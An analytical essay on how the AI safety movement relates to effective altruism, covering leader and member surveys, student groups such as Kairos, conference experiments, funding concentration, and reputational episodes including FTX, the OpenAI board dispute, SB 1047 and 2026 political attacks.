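One commenter replying to MacAskill questioned whether AI safety should be a social movement. The commenter argued that most global health work isn't part of one, and that AI safety might avoid much of the groupthink that worried MacAskill if it weren't either. Another commenter answered that global health outside EA has even bigger problems.

A third view in the same discussion explains why AI safety's supporters want a community. A donor who wants to distribute bednets can pay people who aren't committed to the cause, because the task is clear. Nobody has a clear list of tasks for preventing an AI catastrophe, so the field needs people who care enough to work out for themselves what to do. Without such people, donors tend to fund work that only sounds good. This is a reason for AI safety to have a community, but that community doesn't have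 to be EA.

Independence from EA would not make the field open to outsiders either. Transformer describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which let them escape academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In an earlier forum discussion, one commenter warned that a separate AI safety discipline could end up like cybersecurity, where engineers build dangerous systems and specialists patch the most obvious holes afterwards. Barnes's plan avoids this only if AI safety grows among the people who build AI. A movement that left EA, but whose members then talked mainly to each other, would have the drawbacks of separation without the main benefit.

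### What leaders, experts and members said

Before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, the organisers asked senior people in EA to rate statements about the relationship between EA and AI safety on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also asked AI safety experts to rate most of these statements, and attendees of the 2024 forum rated them again.

| Statement | Leaders, 2023 (average) | AI safety experts, 2023 | Leaders, 2024 |
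|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people outside EA | 5.7 | Strongest support from governance specialists | Strongest agreement of all |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present or assume EA ideas | 5.4 | Strong support from governance specialists | Agreement |
| Most EA outreach should cover AI safety | 5.6 | Strongest support from technical specialists | Agreement |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of AI safety | 4.6 | Divided | Agreement, but many neutral answers |
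| EA should promote AI safety ideas more than its other ideas | No consensus | Divided | Slight disagreement |
| All EA Global conferences should become cause-specific | 3.1 | – | – |

The leaders wanted AI safety outreach without EA, but they also wanted EA outreach to include AI safety. These answers are consistent if AI safety is to relate to EA as global health does. An EA course can teach students about malaria without anyone expecting malaria nurses to take the course. The low score for cause-specific conferences also fits, since most leaders wanted to add places for AI safety while keeping the events where people from different causes meet. However, opinions on the conferences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

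Leaders who explained their answers mostly said that treating EA and AI safety as the same could harm both. One reason was that EA's view of AI safety seemed too narrow and left out some obviously good work. Two respondents were uneasy about CEA doing AI safety work at all, and two others hoped EA would pass on useful habits to the field, such as setting priorities rigorously.

Only 19 experts replied, so the difference between governance and technical specialists could easily be due to chance. The difference does make sense, though, because people who work on policy have to persuade officials and voters, most of whom have never heard of EA. The experts were also unsure whether AI safety needed separate offices in cities where EA already had them. They supported widening the field more clearly than creating a complete set of new institutions.

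Among the 36 ordinary members who answered a similar survey, seven wrote that EA and AI safety should stay distinct, four wanted separate infrastructure, such as an AI safety counterpart to CEA, and one stressed the continuing connection between them. The question was open-ended, so these counts show what people thought to mention rather than how many agreed. On whether to focus more on building particular fields than on building EA, members averaged 4.1 and leaders 4.7. In such a small group of volunteers, this is at most a hint that members were less keen than leaders to put specific fields first. When Aldred raised the question of conferences in 2025, Jason suggested making some, but not all, of them cause-specific, while a user called Dr Kassim thought specialised conferences would allow deeper collaboration.

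In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, support for drawing in people from outside EA was as strong as before. The only significant change was a drop of more than a point, on a seven-point scale, in support for promoting AI safety above EA's other ideas. If the two groups held the same views, a difference that large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand, though the different guest list could account for it. Even so, the leaders of 2024 did not want AI safety to become independent by turning EA into a recruiting arm for it.

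### How far the two had separated by 2026

In October 2025, MacAskill described "the rise of the AI safety movement" in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* as having happened alongside EA. By then, separate names and organisations were easy to find.

AI safety has conferences that require no interest in EA. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes a summit in New Delhi that AI Safety Connect held with an Indian organisation for digital inclusion. The speakers included new participants, such as ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and a vice president of the World Bank. They also included Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's longest-standing donors, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

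Advocacy groups have also reached politicians directly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reported that the campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. ControlAI advertises to the public and cold-emails politicians. Some people had advised it to talk about current problems instead of extinction, and Alfour considers the results proof that they were wrong. The figures come from the campaign itself and count expressions of support, not laws. But they suggest that a group can explain extinction risk to lawmakers without first introducing them to EA, as Nash and Manheim would have expected.

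The Future of Life Institute, which took part in the field's early grant-making, puts pressure on companies under its own name. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had asked a panel of AI academics and governance experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest overall grades, C+ or C, and all eight got Ds and Fs for their plans to manage superintelligence safely. Five of the eight were willing to answer the institute's questions.

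*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of documents on hiring, finds strong routes into technical research for young people but a shortage of senior researchers to mentor them. Routes into policy work are less robust. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety, also funds other groups' projects, including opinion polls on alignment by the research group CaML. The shortage of senior people strengthens the case for recruiting outside EA, since experienced officials and professors are less likely than students to join a new movement in order to change jobs.

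Effective altruism and AI safety are still closely connected at the top of the field. In February 2026 CEA ran a summit for leaders in existential risk, where most discussions were about AI. One commenter on the attendees' survey thought the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups with distinct outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people around Anthropic. If the 30 per cent guess is roughly right, most of the field's thinking already happens outside the network that CEA brings together. That network still has unusual influence because it includes people who decide where money goes.

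The field has separated least from EA in its funding. If Coefficient Giving, the donors whom Longview advises and the OpenAI Foundation all give as much to AI safety in 2026 as forecast, Coefficient Giving will provide over 60 per cent of their combined total. Counting government and company spending would lower that share, perhaps by a lot. But EA provides a tiny share of the funding for global health, the field that Barnes took as the model, and few health ministries would notice if EA's donors lost interest in malaria. In AI safety, many organisations that never mention EA would have to look for a new funder if Coefficient Giving changed its mind about AI.

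## Student groups, conferences and courses that serve both

In July 2022 Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment into the longtermist part of effective altruism, wrote a memo for a retreat. The memo, published a year later as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), advised recruiters who cared most about existential risk to talk more about that risk and less about EA and longtermism. Most of these recruiters had discovered the subject through EA, so they introduced newcomers first to impartial altruism, then to the distant future, and then to AI, as they had learned it themselves. Zabel doubted that anyone starting from scratch would choose this order, because it would be simpler to tell people that new technology might soon kill them and everyone they love.

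Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had already made a similar case in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. Nanda argued that anyone who sees at least a 1 per cent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in their lifetime, and at least a 0.1 per cent chance of biological threats doing so, has enough reason to act. On this view, moral philosophy in the introductory material is a distraction.

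Zabel wanted to move a moderate share of the effort for a few years while continuing to recruit through EA. She conceded that a surprisingly large fraction of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come in through EA, even given the effort put into that route. Ollie Base of CEA suggested that if EA had settled on a simpler pitch in the early 2010s, when its main message was about effective charities, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. Another commenter, Jelle Donders, feared that people who join for existential risk may not switch to other work if priorities change.

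By 2025 Zabel herself thought that recruiters had moved too far from EA.

### From one kind of student group to two

Student groups changed the most. According to *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on the experience of 13 groups, the number of university AI safety groups rose from almost none to about 70 within a few years. Many split off from EA groups.

*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) compares AI safety and EA student groups ("CB" stands for community building). It was written by an organiser who had run Stanford's EA group before helping to run an AI safety group at MIT. At MIT, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar publicity. They also attracted around two dozen students who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience, while the EA programmes attracted very few.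 The organiser saw the same pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though probably with smaller gaps. MIT is an unusually good place to recruit for a technical subject, and applications don't show who will still be involved in five years.

The same people and the same money supported both EA and AI safety student groups. CEA's *Uni Groups Team* ran joint applications for organisers of either kind, and advertised for a co-founder to turn its support for AI safety groups into a separate organisation, which became Kairos in mid-2024. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Kairos would take over Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety student groups, and told EA groups to apply to CEA instead. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to hand over its small grant programmes where it could, and that it still thought student groups were doing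 extremely valuable work. Most of the money for both kinds of group still comes from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

That foundation has since given Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos (2026) reports that its Pathfinder programme grew from 15 student organisers a semester to more than 100. At $25 million a year, the grant is larger than CEA's total spending in 2025, though it also pays for research training and workshops. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities and are looking for students to start more.

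The record for EA groups is patchier. In the Netherlands, about 291 students completed a university group's introductory EA course in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, while organisers noticed a lot of interest in AI safety. CEA's programmes as a whole shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024. They then recovered, as Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, show with these figures for the student groups that CEA supports:

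| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course graduates, most groups | about 650 | about 700 |
| Introductory course graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 |
| Highly engaged members, most groups | about 200 | about 275 |
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 |

Together, the groups had about 23 per cent more graduates and about 52 per cent more highly engaged members. Part of this may come from CEA supporting more groups. Much of the increase came from a few universities that received extra attention, including Stanford, where CEA helped revive a group. MacAskill wrote in October 2025 that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campus, which can be true even while CEA's totals rise. The figures don't show how many EA groups closed or renamed themselves as AI safety groups.

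### One student's route

A hypothetical example shows how the programmes connect. Leah, a second-year computer science student, wants to do some good with her degree and signs up for the introductory course at her university's EA group, where AI is one of several causes.

When a student finishes a group's introductory programme, the organiser may suggest getting career advice. Before 2025 that usually meant 80,000 Hours. One forum user has proposed that organisers might now suggest 80,000 Hours for AI, Animal Advocacy Careers for animals, and Probably Good for anything else. Some groups also give their own advice. One organiser had made one-to-one conversations with a mentor compulsory in the introductory programme, using a worksheet from 80,000 Hours.

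Leah then applies to EA Global. CEA accepted about three quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024, but only about half of those applying for the first time to its 2025 Bay Area conference. She gets in, and many of the talks and people there focus on AI. Afterwards she looks at the EA website's opportunities board and finds the *Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos's programme for students who run or want to start AI safety groups. The board lists it under AI safety and also as a way to become more involved in EA, even though a group Leah starts may compete with her old one for members.

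Kairos gives the student a mentor and $500 to get started. She also attends one of its short workshops, which Kairos considers the best way it knows to move people who are already interested into full-time work. She then applies to SPAR, its research training programme, which received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. Chin and Rodskog write that it is not uncommon for top students to go from vague interest to full-time work in six to twelve months.

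Several organisations could then count Leah as a success. CEA tracks people who used its programmes in the previous three years and now have a high-impact job, though it says it does not claim to have caused every career change it counts. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of them. Because the same person can appear in both sets of figures, comparing them can't show whether EA groups or AI safety groups recruit better.

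If Leah had decided to work on malaria, the course and the conference would still have helped her, but the things she joined after that would not have been much use.

### Is it honest to recruit with an open question?

Leah signed up for a course about how to do good. Nobody lies to her, but her organisers may have expected from the start that the best students would choose AI. Zabel found this "a bit dicey", even when recruiters sincerely believe that the reasoning leads to AI.

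Organisers at the University of Chicago were also uneasy about recommending 80,000 Hours, even before Bowerman announced that it would focus on AGI, because they knew how much its career advice already leaned towards AI. Commenting on the announcement, Noah Birnbaum wrote that the group always asked students to sign up for the advice at the end of the introductory course, and had presented it as very good for all kinds of EA careers. Birnbaum now expected the organisers to stop recommending it. A former organiser, henryj, added that the offer of personal advice had been a "powerful carrot", and that new members who had not yet chosen a cause would need to find such advice elsewhere.

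Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours hoped the new focus would at least make things clearer, since students could decide for themselves whether they wanted advice with that emphasis. Nick Laing disagreed. He wrote that the old service had given an impression of openness, but that sending a student to advisers whose advice could lead only to AI felt like "a bit of a bait and switch". Nanda replied that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, being honest about them was far better than merely appearing open.

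Nanda is right about 80,000 Hours. Recommending the service would be the bait and switch Laing feared only if organisers didn't explain its focus, and Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested that they do explain it. But explaining the focus doesn't replace the general advice that students have lost, which was Laing's other complaint.

Jason, who had compared career advisers to therapists, thought advisers have to decide how much to listen to people and how much to influence them before they can sensibly ask how open to be about their own views. He placed advisers on a range from counselling to recruiting. Somewhere in between is what doctors call shared decision-making, where doctor and patient choose a treatment together.

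By this reasoning, an organiser who believes in AI safety can run an open course honestly, as long as the help students get depends on their own conclusions. A good test is whether the organiser would work as hard to help Leah find a job in global health as one in AI safety. Judging the group by how many members go into AI makes this equal effort less likely, because it rewards organisers for spending time with students who already lean towards AI.

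Jessica McCurdy, who worked on CEA's support for student groups, wrote in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023) that she thought it was generally bad to build an EA group in order to persuade people to take certain careers. She thought groups should introduce ideas and connect people with opportunities. Another member of CEA's groups team advised organisers to say early on that AI safety is many people's current best guess, and that they might be wrong.

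Telling students this makes the course more honest, but some may adopt the best guess they have just heard. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by a former Columbia organiser, expresses strong concern about how little the group's members compared causes for themselves. The organiser suspected that many deferred to organisations like 80,000 Hours but wouldn't admit it, and suggested writing programmes in which members work through their own priorities. These would also give groups a better way to judge their success, by how well members reason rather than which cause they choose.

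Recruiting directly for AI safety does not remove the problem either. *AI Safety University Organizing* describes a workshop where group leaders voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks (some votes counted as halves). But they voted 8 to 3.5 against the statement that they should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, including about how gloomy they were. Some may have objected only to sharing their gloom. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires described a gentler approach. The group first presented its course as being about AI's risks and effects on society, and let the readings introduce catastrophic risks gradually. One regular participant, a physics professor, had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research.

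### Which group a campus needs

In the 2023 survey of EA leaders, support for separate EA and AI safety groups at the top 20 universities averaged 5.4 out of 7. Justen and colleagues found that most of the AI safety experts they surveyed agreed, but the experts were unsure about separate groups at the top 100. The following year, Rethink Priorities again found strong support among leaders for separate groups at top universities.

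The experts' hesitation makes sense if good organisers are scarce. A large university can probably support two groups, but at a smaller one the second group might take the only capable organiser from the first. The CEA team member who wanted organisers to be open about AI also worried that if all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other would become irrelevant or disappear. McCurdy was less concerned about campuses with only an EA group, because that group might find the right person to start an AI safety group.

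The same team member gave several reasons to keep EA groups going. The question of how to live a good life attracts talented people who would never join a group about AI. If AI becomes dangerous, it would help to have people with EA's values among those making the decisions. Like MacAskill, the team member thought EA would still be useful if the risks from AI turned out differently than expected. One reader thought the proposals were really about recruitment, which EA already pursued aggressively, and that the movement was mediocre at supporting people once they had joined.

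Someone familiar with the EA and AI safety groups at Carnegie Mellon reported that very few people attended both groups' events. If that is typical, closing either group would lose many people the other is unlikely to reach. AI safety organisers also seem to prefer some distance. At the workshop, they voted 9 to 3.5 against holding joint socials with an EA group, though some suggested occasional joint events as a compromise.

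AI safety groups, and to some extent EA groups, also run the risk that students who become fascinated by AI will end up making it more powerful. The MIT organiser guessed that student groups contribute about 20 times as much to safety research as to improving AI's capabilities. Other commenters doubted the ratio was that high. Some knew people who had gone from AI safety programmes to capabilities work because they couldn't find safety jobs or didn't want them.

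In 2025, MacAskill argued that it was probably a mistake for so many campuses to replace EA groups with AI safety groups. He supposed that a typical member of a student group is 20 and needs three years to start contributing meaningfully to AI safety. A student who joined in 2025 would therefore contribute from 2028 at best, and would have little time to help make AGI safe if it came soon after. He thought a broader group could prepare students for problems that will still matter after AGI arrives, and that university is when people have time to explore big, strange ideas.

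Kairos's experience suggests that some students can contribute much sooner. It used to estimate that its best participants took one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. The table shows how much difference this makes, using seven months as the shorter delay.

| AGI arrives after | Years of work if the student needs three years | Years of work if the student needs seven months |
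|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 2 | 4.4 |
| 10 years | 7 | 9.4 |

The shorter delay determines whether someone contributes at all if AGI arrives within three years, but it hardly matters if AGI takes ten.

But Kairos is describing only its most promising participants, perhaps the top 30 per cent of Pathfinder and the top 10 per cent of SPAR. Some of them dropped out of university to start sooner, which is a big risk to take on an uncertain forecast. MacAskill was describing almost all students, so both estimates could be right. Together they suggest that AI safety groups can get results quickly by finding a few exceptional people, while most members would gain more from an education that is still useful if AGI comes later. Kairos is also hiring and expanding because of its new estimate, so it has an interest in the estimate being right.

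MacAskill acknowledged a strong argument on the other side, that AI safety is booming and a university with only an EA group will miss the chance to recruit students drawn to the field. His best guess was that campuses should have both groups where possible, with shared events on preparing for AGI, and that AI safety groups should cover more than safety. This is close to what the leaders wanted in 2023. The main disagreement is about campuses with only enough organisers for one group, where MacAskill said his view would depend on local details.

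### What happened when a conference narrowed its focus

In February 2024, CEA held a Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (Lorenz, Burduk and Isobel P, 2024) reports that 820 people attended and 184 of them answered a survey. Of those respondents, 37 per cent found it more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34 per cent about as valuable and 9 per cent less valuable. The other 20 per cent had never been to a standard EA Global, so nearly half of those who could compare the two found the narrower event more valuable.

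Attendees averaged 6.7 one-to-one meetings, up from 5.2 at the 2023 conferences, but they were only slightly more likely to recommend the event (8.78 out of 10, compared with 8.70). Some complained that it gave AI too much attention relative to other catastrophic risks, and some missed hearing from people who worked on different causes. The survey could not include anyone who stayed away because of the theme.

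The theme does not seem to have brought in many new people. About 90 per cent of respondents thought they would probably have come to an ordinary EA Global instead. A couple of first-time attendees with more than 15 years of work experience said they came because of the theme, which matters because the field is short of senior people. CEA could not tell whether the theme had put off just as many senior people who work on other causes.

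CEA drew no firm conclusion and promised more analysis. It held general conferences in London and Boston later that year. It later said it had no plans for another conference on catastrophic risks, but would keep exploring events for particular causes.

Vasco Grilo, a reader, asked whether CEA had considered an AI safety conference without the EA name, which might attract far more people. Frances Lorenz replied that the team had looked into the idea quite a bit but had not settled whether CEA was the right organisation to run one. The 2024 conference was not a test of whether dropping the name would attract more people, because it changed the programme but kept the EA name, and so most attendees would have come anyway.

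## Reputation: what each side risks by association with the other

CEA never tested whether an AI safety conference would draw more people without the EA name. The answer depends on what people associate with the name, which since 2022 has included a cryptocurrency fraud, a boardroom fight at OpenAI and a failed bill in California. Some events in EA have damaged AI safety's reputation, and vice versa.

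### FTX and the charge that EA money steers AI research

FTX's collapse hurt AI safety's reputation as well as its funding. Bankman-Fried was EA's "standard bearer" until his fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). He had also been one of Anthropic's largest early investors, which gave critics a way to link the company to his crimes. Nearly four years after the collapse, the conservative website HotAir was still making that link, under the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026).

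The investment is documented, but an investor's crimes are not evidence about the quality of a company's safety research. The "spiritual" part deserves more thought. Critics have long complained that EA's ideas can be used to justify making as much money as possible in order to give it away later. Someone who thinks such reasoning helped lead Bankman-Fried to fraud may also distrust people who would take drastic steps to reduce a small chance of extinction, because in both cases a huge expected benefit could be used to excuse harm done along the way. That worry about the reasoning is fair, but it doesn't apply to people who fear AI simply because they think it might kill them.

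Nobody has good figures on how much the scandal changed outsiders' opinions. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that EA's ideas are now rebounding in technology circles that could become much richer as more AI companies go public.

Gebru's essay in *Wired* mentioned the scandal, but her main charge did not depend on it. She argued that EA considered preventing an AGI from exterminating humanity the most pressing problem, and that billionaires who agreed had instead funded companies and research groups trying to build a "beneficial" AGI. In her account, OpenAI, one of these companies, set off a race to build larger language models when it released GPT-3 in 2020. These models produced hateful text and disinformation, so she argued that money meant for safety had paid for systems that harmed marginalised people. Her other examples included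 Anthropic, which had raised $704 million, mostly from donors she linked to EA, and an AI safety workshop at a leading conference that offered $100,000 in prizes for papers. The workshop advertised Bankman-Fried's foundation as its sponsor, though the foundation's staff had resigned two weeks earlier.

She was right that funders shape a field. Transformer reports that a close-knit group of EA-aligned donors pays for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. People in AI safety who think Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up the AI race would accept another part of her argument.

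Her argument is weaker where it holds EA responsible for the whole race to build large language models. Her evidence linking Musk and Peter Thiel to EA is that both spoke at its conferences and that Musk once called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Several of the products she criticised came from Meta and Stability AI, and she gave no evidence that EA money paid for them. Google had published the design GPT is based on before OpenAI used it, so companies would probably have raced to build these models without EA's help.

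The person who reposted the essay on the EA Forum was interested in setting up a database of misinformation about EA. One reader thought this would waste time and put off the careful people EA hoped to attract. Another believed Gebru was wrong to say that investors had captured EA, but suggested that the best way to disprove this was to work on the harms she described, such as automated propaganda and the exploitation of workers who label data. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* similarly suggested that critics like Gebru could be natural allies because they also worry about powerful, unaccountable companies, though Gebru had recently been scathing about EA on Twitter.

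Academics had doubts about the field before either the fraud or the essay. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that they were as suspicious of alignment researchers as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A change of name can reduce that suspicion only a little, because it comes from the group's beliefs and closeness.

### The OpenAI board and SB 1047

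In November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, events in AI began to damage EA's reputation. On the 17th, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of the charity that housed CEA. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Many people in the technology industry concluded that EA's fears about AI had almost destroyed a successful company.

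The vote is a problem for this interpretation because the two directors with EA ties could not have dismissed Altman alone. A majority of the six-member board required four votes, and the other two came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora.

EA Forum users were still arguing in 2025 about whether EA and AI safety were behind the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. The argument took place in the comments on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post whose title borrows the board's phrase. One commenter wrote that D'Angelo, whose vote was necessary, was not from EA or AI safety as far as they knew, which suggested that the board had other reasons. Another replied that the accusations were almost entirely about breaches of safety rules, and that both camps saw the conflict as a referendum on EA and AI safety by the time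 Sutskever changed sides. A third denied that the board had seen it that way, and added that even a director with no particular interest in safety should be willing to dismiss a chief executive for such behaviour.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI had reinstated Altman by then, so its summary does not settle the matter. EA's reputation depended less on the board's reasons than on what people believed those reasons were. The directors said very little in public at the time, so others could supply a motive for them.

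The same suspicion arose in politics over California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required companies developing the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

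Opponents wrote that the centre and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had effectively drafted the bill. They argued that legislators had turned to EA-funded groups because no one else had come forward, and that the groups' official-sounding names hid where their ideas came from. One opponent defined AI safety as a merger of EA with older political interests that wanted to control AI.

The funding does not show that the bill was bad. Respected AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, opposed it, but it had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are at least as eminent and did not come out of EA. The complaint about candour is harder to dismiss. Opponents quoted MIRI's statement that many people at other AI safety organisations shared its views but gave the public a watered-down version. If that is true, legislators heard arguments about bioterrorism from people whose main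 fear was losing control of AI. Those arguments could still be correct, but legislators had a reasonable interest in knowing what else their advisers wanted.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. He did not mention EA, so it is unclear whether the attacks on EA affected his decision.

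The fight over SB 1047 also showed that the EA label is a poor guide to what a company with EA ties will do. Some opponents said supporters were presenting the bill as one that Anthropic backed, whereas Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says that Anthropic publicly opposed it and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker law. But Anthropic's position changed during the debate. It asked for major amendments in July 2024, got some of them, and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

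AI's growing prominence has also exposed EA to the accusation that it attracts people with global poverty and then steers them towards AI. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch: From Global Poverty To AI Doomerism* makes this accusation in its title. Global health received about half of the money that EA-related organisations moved in 2025, which is far too much for it to be merely a front. The accusation is fairer to some recruitment, in which organisers taught students about malaria and hoped they would choose AI. But people who raise money for bednets have to answer it too, even if they have never tried to interest anyone in AI.

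### How politicians used the label in 2026

In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI leaders had called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking EA by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" lobbying for tougher regulation. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes how the administration's social media posts cast effective altruists as the enemy.

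Conservative news outlets took up the theme within days. In the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned whether organisations that warn about AI are independent. The New York Post attacked METR, which measures what AI systems can do, because Amodei had proposed giving its evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, traced METR to leading figures in EA and noted that Bankman-Fried had been a follower of the movement.

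Most of these attacks attribute to EA the claim that AI could be catastrophic, then discredit EA without examining the claim. This is a poor way to decide whether AI is dangerous, because the evidence is the same whoever presents it. But it is reasonable to ask about METR's connections, since the public would have to trust its evaluators to report what they saw inside the companies. Transformer, which is far friendlier to AI safety, had already described many such connections. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it had hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. According to Transformer's sources, people generally handled the resulting tensions in good faith, but the ties at least created the appearance of conflicts of interest.

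EA's membership also makes it easy to attack from more than one side. Gebru described its members as overwhelmingly white and male. Forlini cites survey figures from 2024 that are broadly consistent with this description: 75 per cent of members were white and about 69 per cent were male. In the same survey, 70 per cent leaned left, which helps the administration present EA as a partisan opponent.

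It is hard to tell whether the campaign has worked. Forlini points to a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and says hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. The campaign could still succeed without changing public opinion by making Republican legislators unwilling to support a bill their colleagues associate with EA.

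Others attack EA for being too friendly to the industry. Williams thinks the movement is too close to AI companies to stop them and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Hendrycks, writing in the same magazine, AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs. Two years earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had treated Hendrycks as EA's representative in California. So the EA label can refer to people who want to stop AI or to people who are building it, and an organisation that distances itself from one group may look closer to the other.

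### Does dropping the name help?

Many people in AI safety responded to FTX by distancing themselves from EA. Most of the AI safety experts whom Justen and colleagues surveyed in 2023 agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should usually drop the brand, even though most also thought that engaging with EA improved people's work on AI safety. The sample was small and drawn from people CEA staff knew.

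The experts' view of EA's reputation was less negative than this advice suggests. The survey asked them how they thought people outside EA who did important AI safety work saw the movement. The 13 answers averaged 4.0, with as many favourable as unfavourable and several neutral. These were impressions of other people's opinions, and the experts may rarely have met the people who disliked EA most.

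Dropping the EA name can make sense even if as many people like EA as dislike it. Suppose that out of 100 engineers who hear about a course, 30 like EA, 30 dislike it and 40 have no opinion. If half of those who dislike EA would avoid a course with its name, using the name would lose the course 15 people. Most of those who like EA would come anyway if the subject interested them, so using the name would attract few extra people. The calculation changes if engineers later discover the connection and feel deceived by the organisers.

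METR and the Center for AI Safety don't have EA in their names, but political critics have already found their connections to it and attacked both organisations. Opponents of SB 1047 also used the centre's neutral name to accuse it of hiding something. A neutral name works best with people who don't care about EA either way, such as students choosing a course, and gives little protection against a journalist or lobbyist who looks for ties.

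A company or person that publicly argues for limits on AI would face some hostility even without a link to EA. Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

MacAskill thinks EA should stop worrying about its image. In 2025 he wrote that after FTX collapsed, the movement had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for the brand when it should have asked which ideas were true and important. He argued that this had failed even as public relations, because after years of talk about improving the brand, online discussion had withered and more people believed that EA was finished. He also argued that it had made people less willing to follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. He did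 not claim to know what people should have done immediately after the collapse.

He also argues that EA will always be controversial because it promotes ideas that most people don't already accept. It has angered the left through its billionaires, the right through SB 1047 and the technology industry through Altman's dismissal. Caution can no longer make EA popular with everyone, he reasons, so speaking freely does it less harm than before. The administration's attacks a year later fit his prediction, and the growth in CEA's programmes in 2025 suggests that a controversial name need not stop people from joining.

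But nobody knows how EA would have done with less caution, and his argument is better suited to a movement that wants to debate ideas than to an organisation that needs votes. However controversial EA already is, each mention of it still makes it harder to persuade a Republican senator to back safety testing. That is a good reason not to bring EA up, but not a good reason to deny a connection to it when asked.

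### What Anthropic's leaders have said about EA

In a 2025 article in *Wired*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that she was not "the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term, and had the impression that it was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme" there. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* called it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak, and listed some of them:

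- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge. Askell was the 67th.
- Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025.
- Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of EA's largest funders, were early investors.
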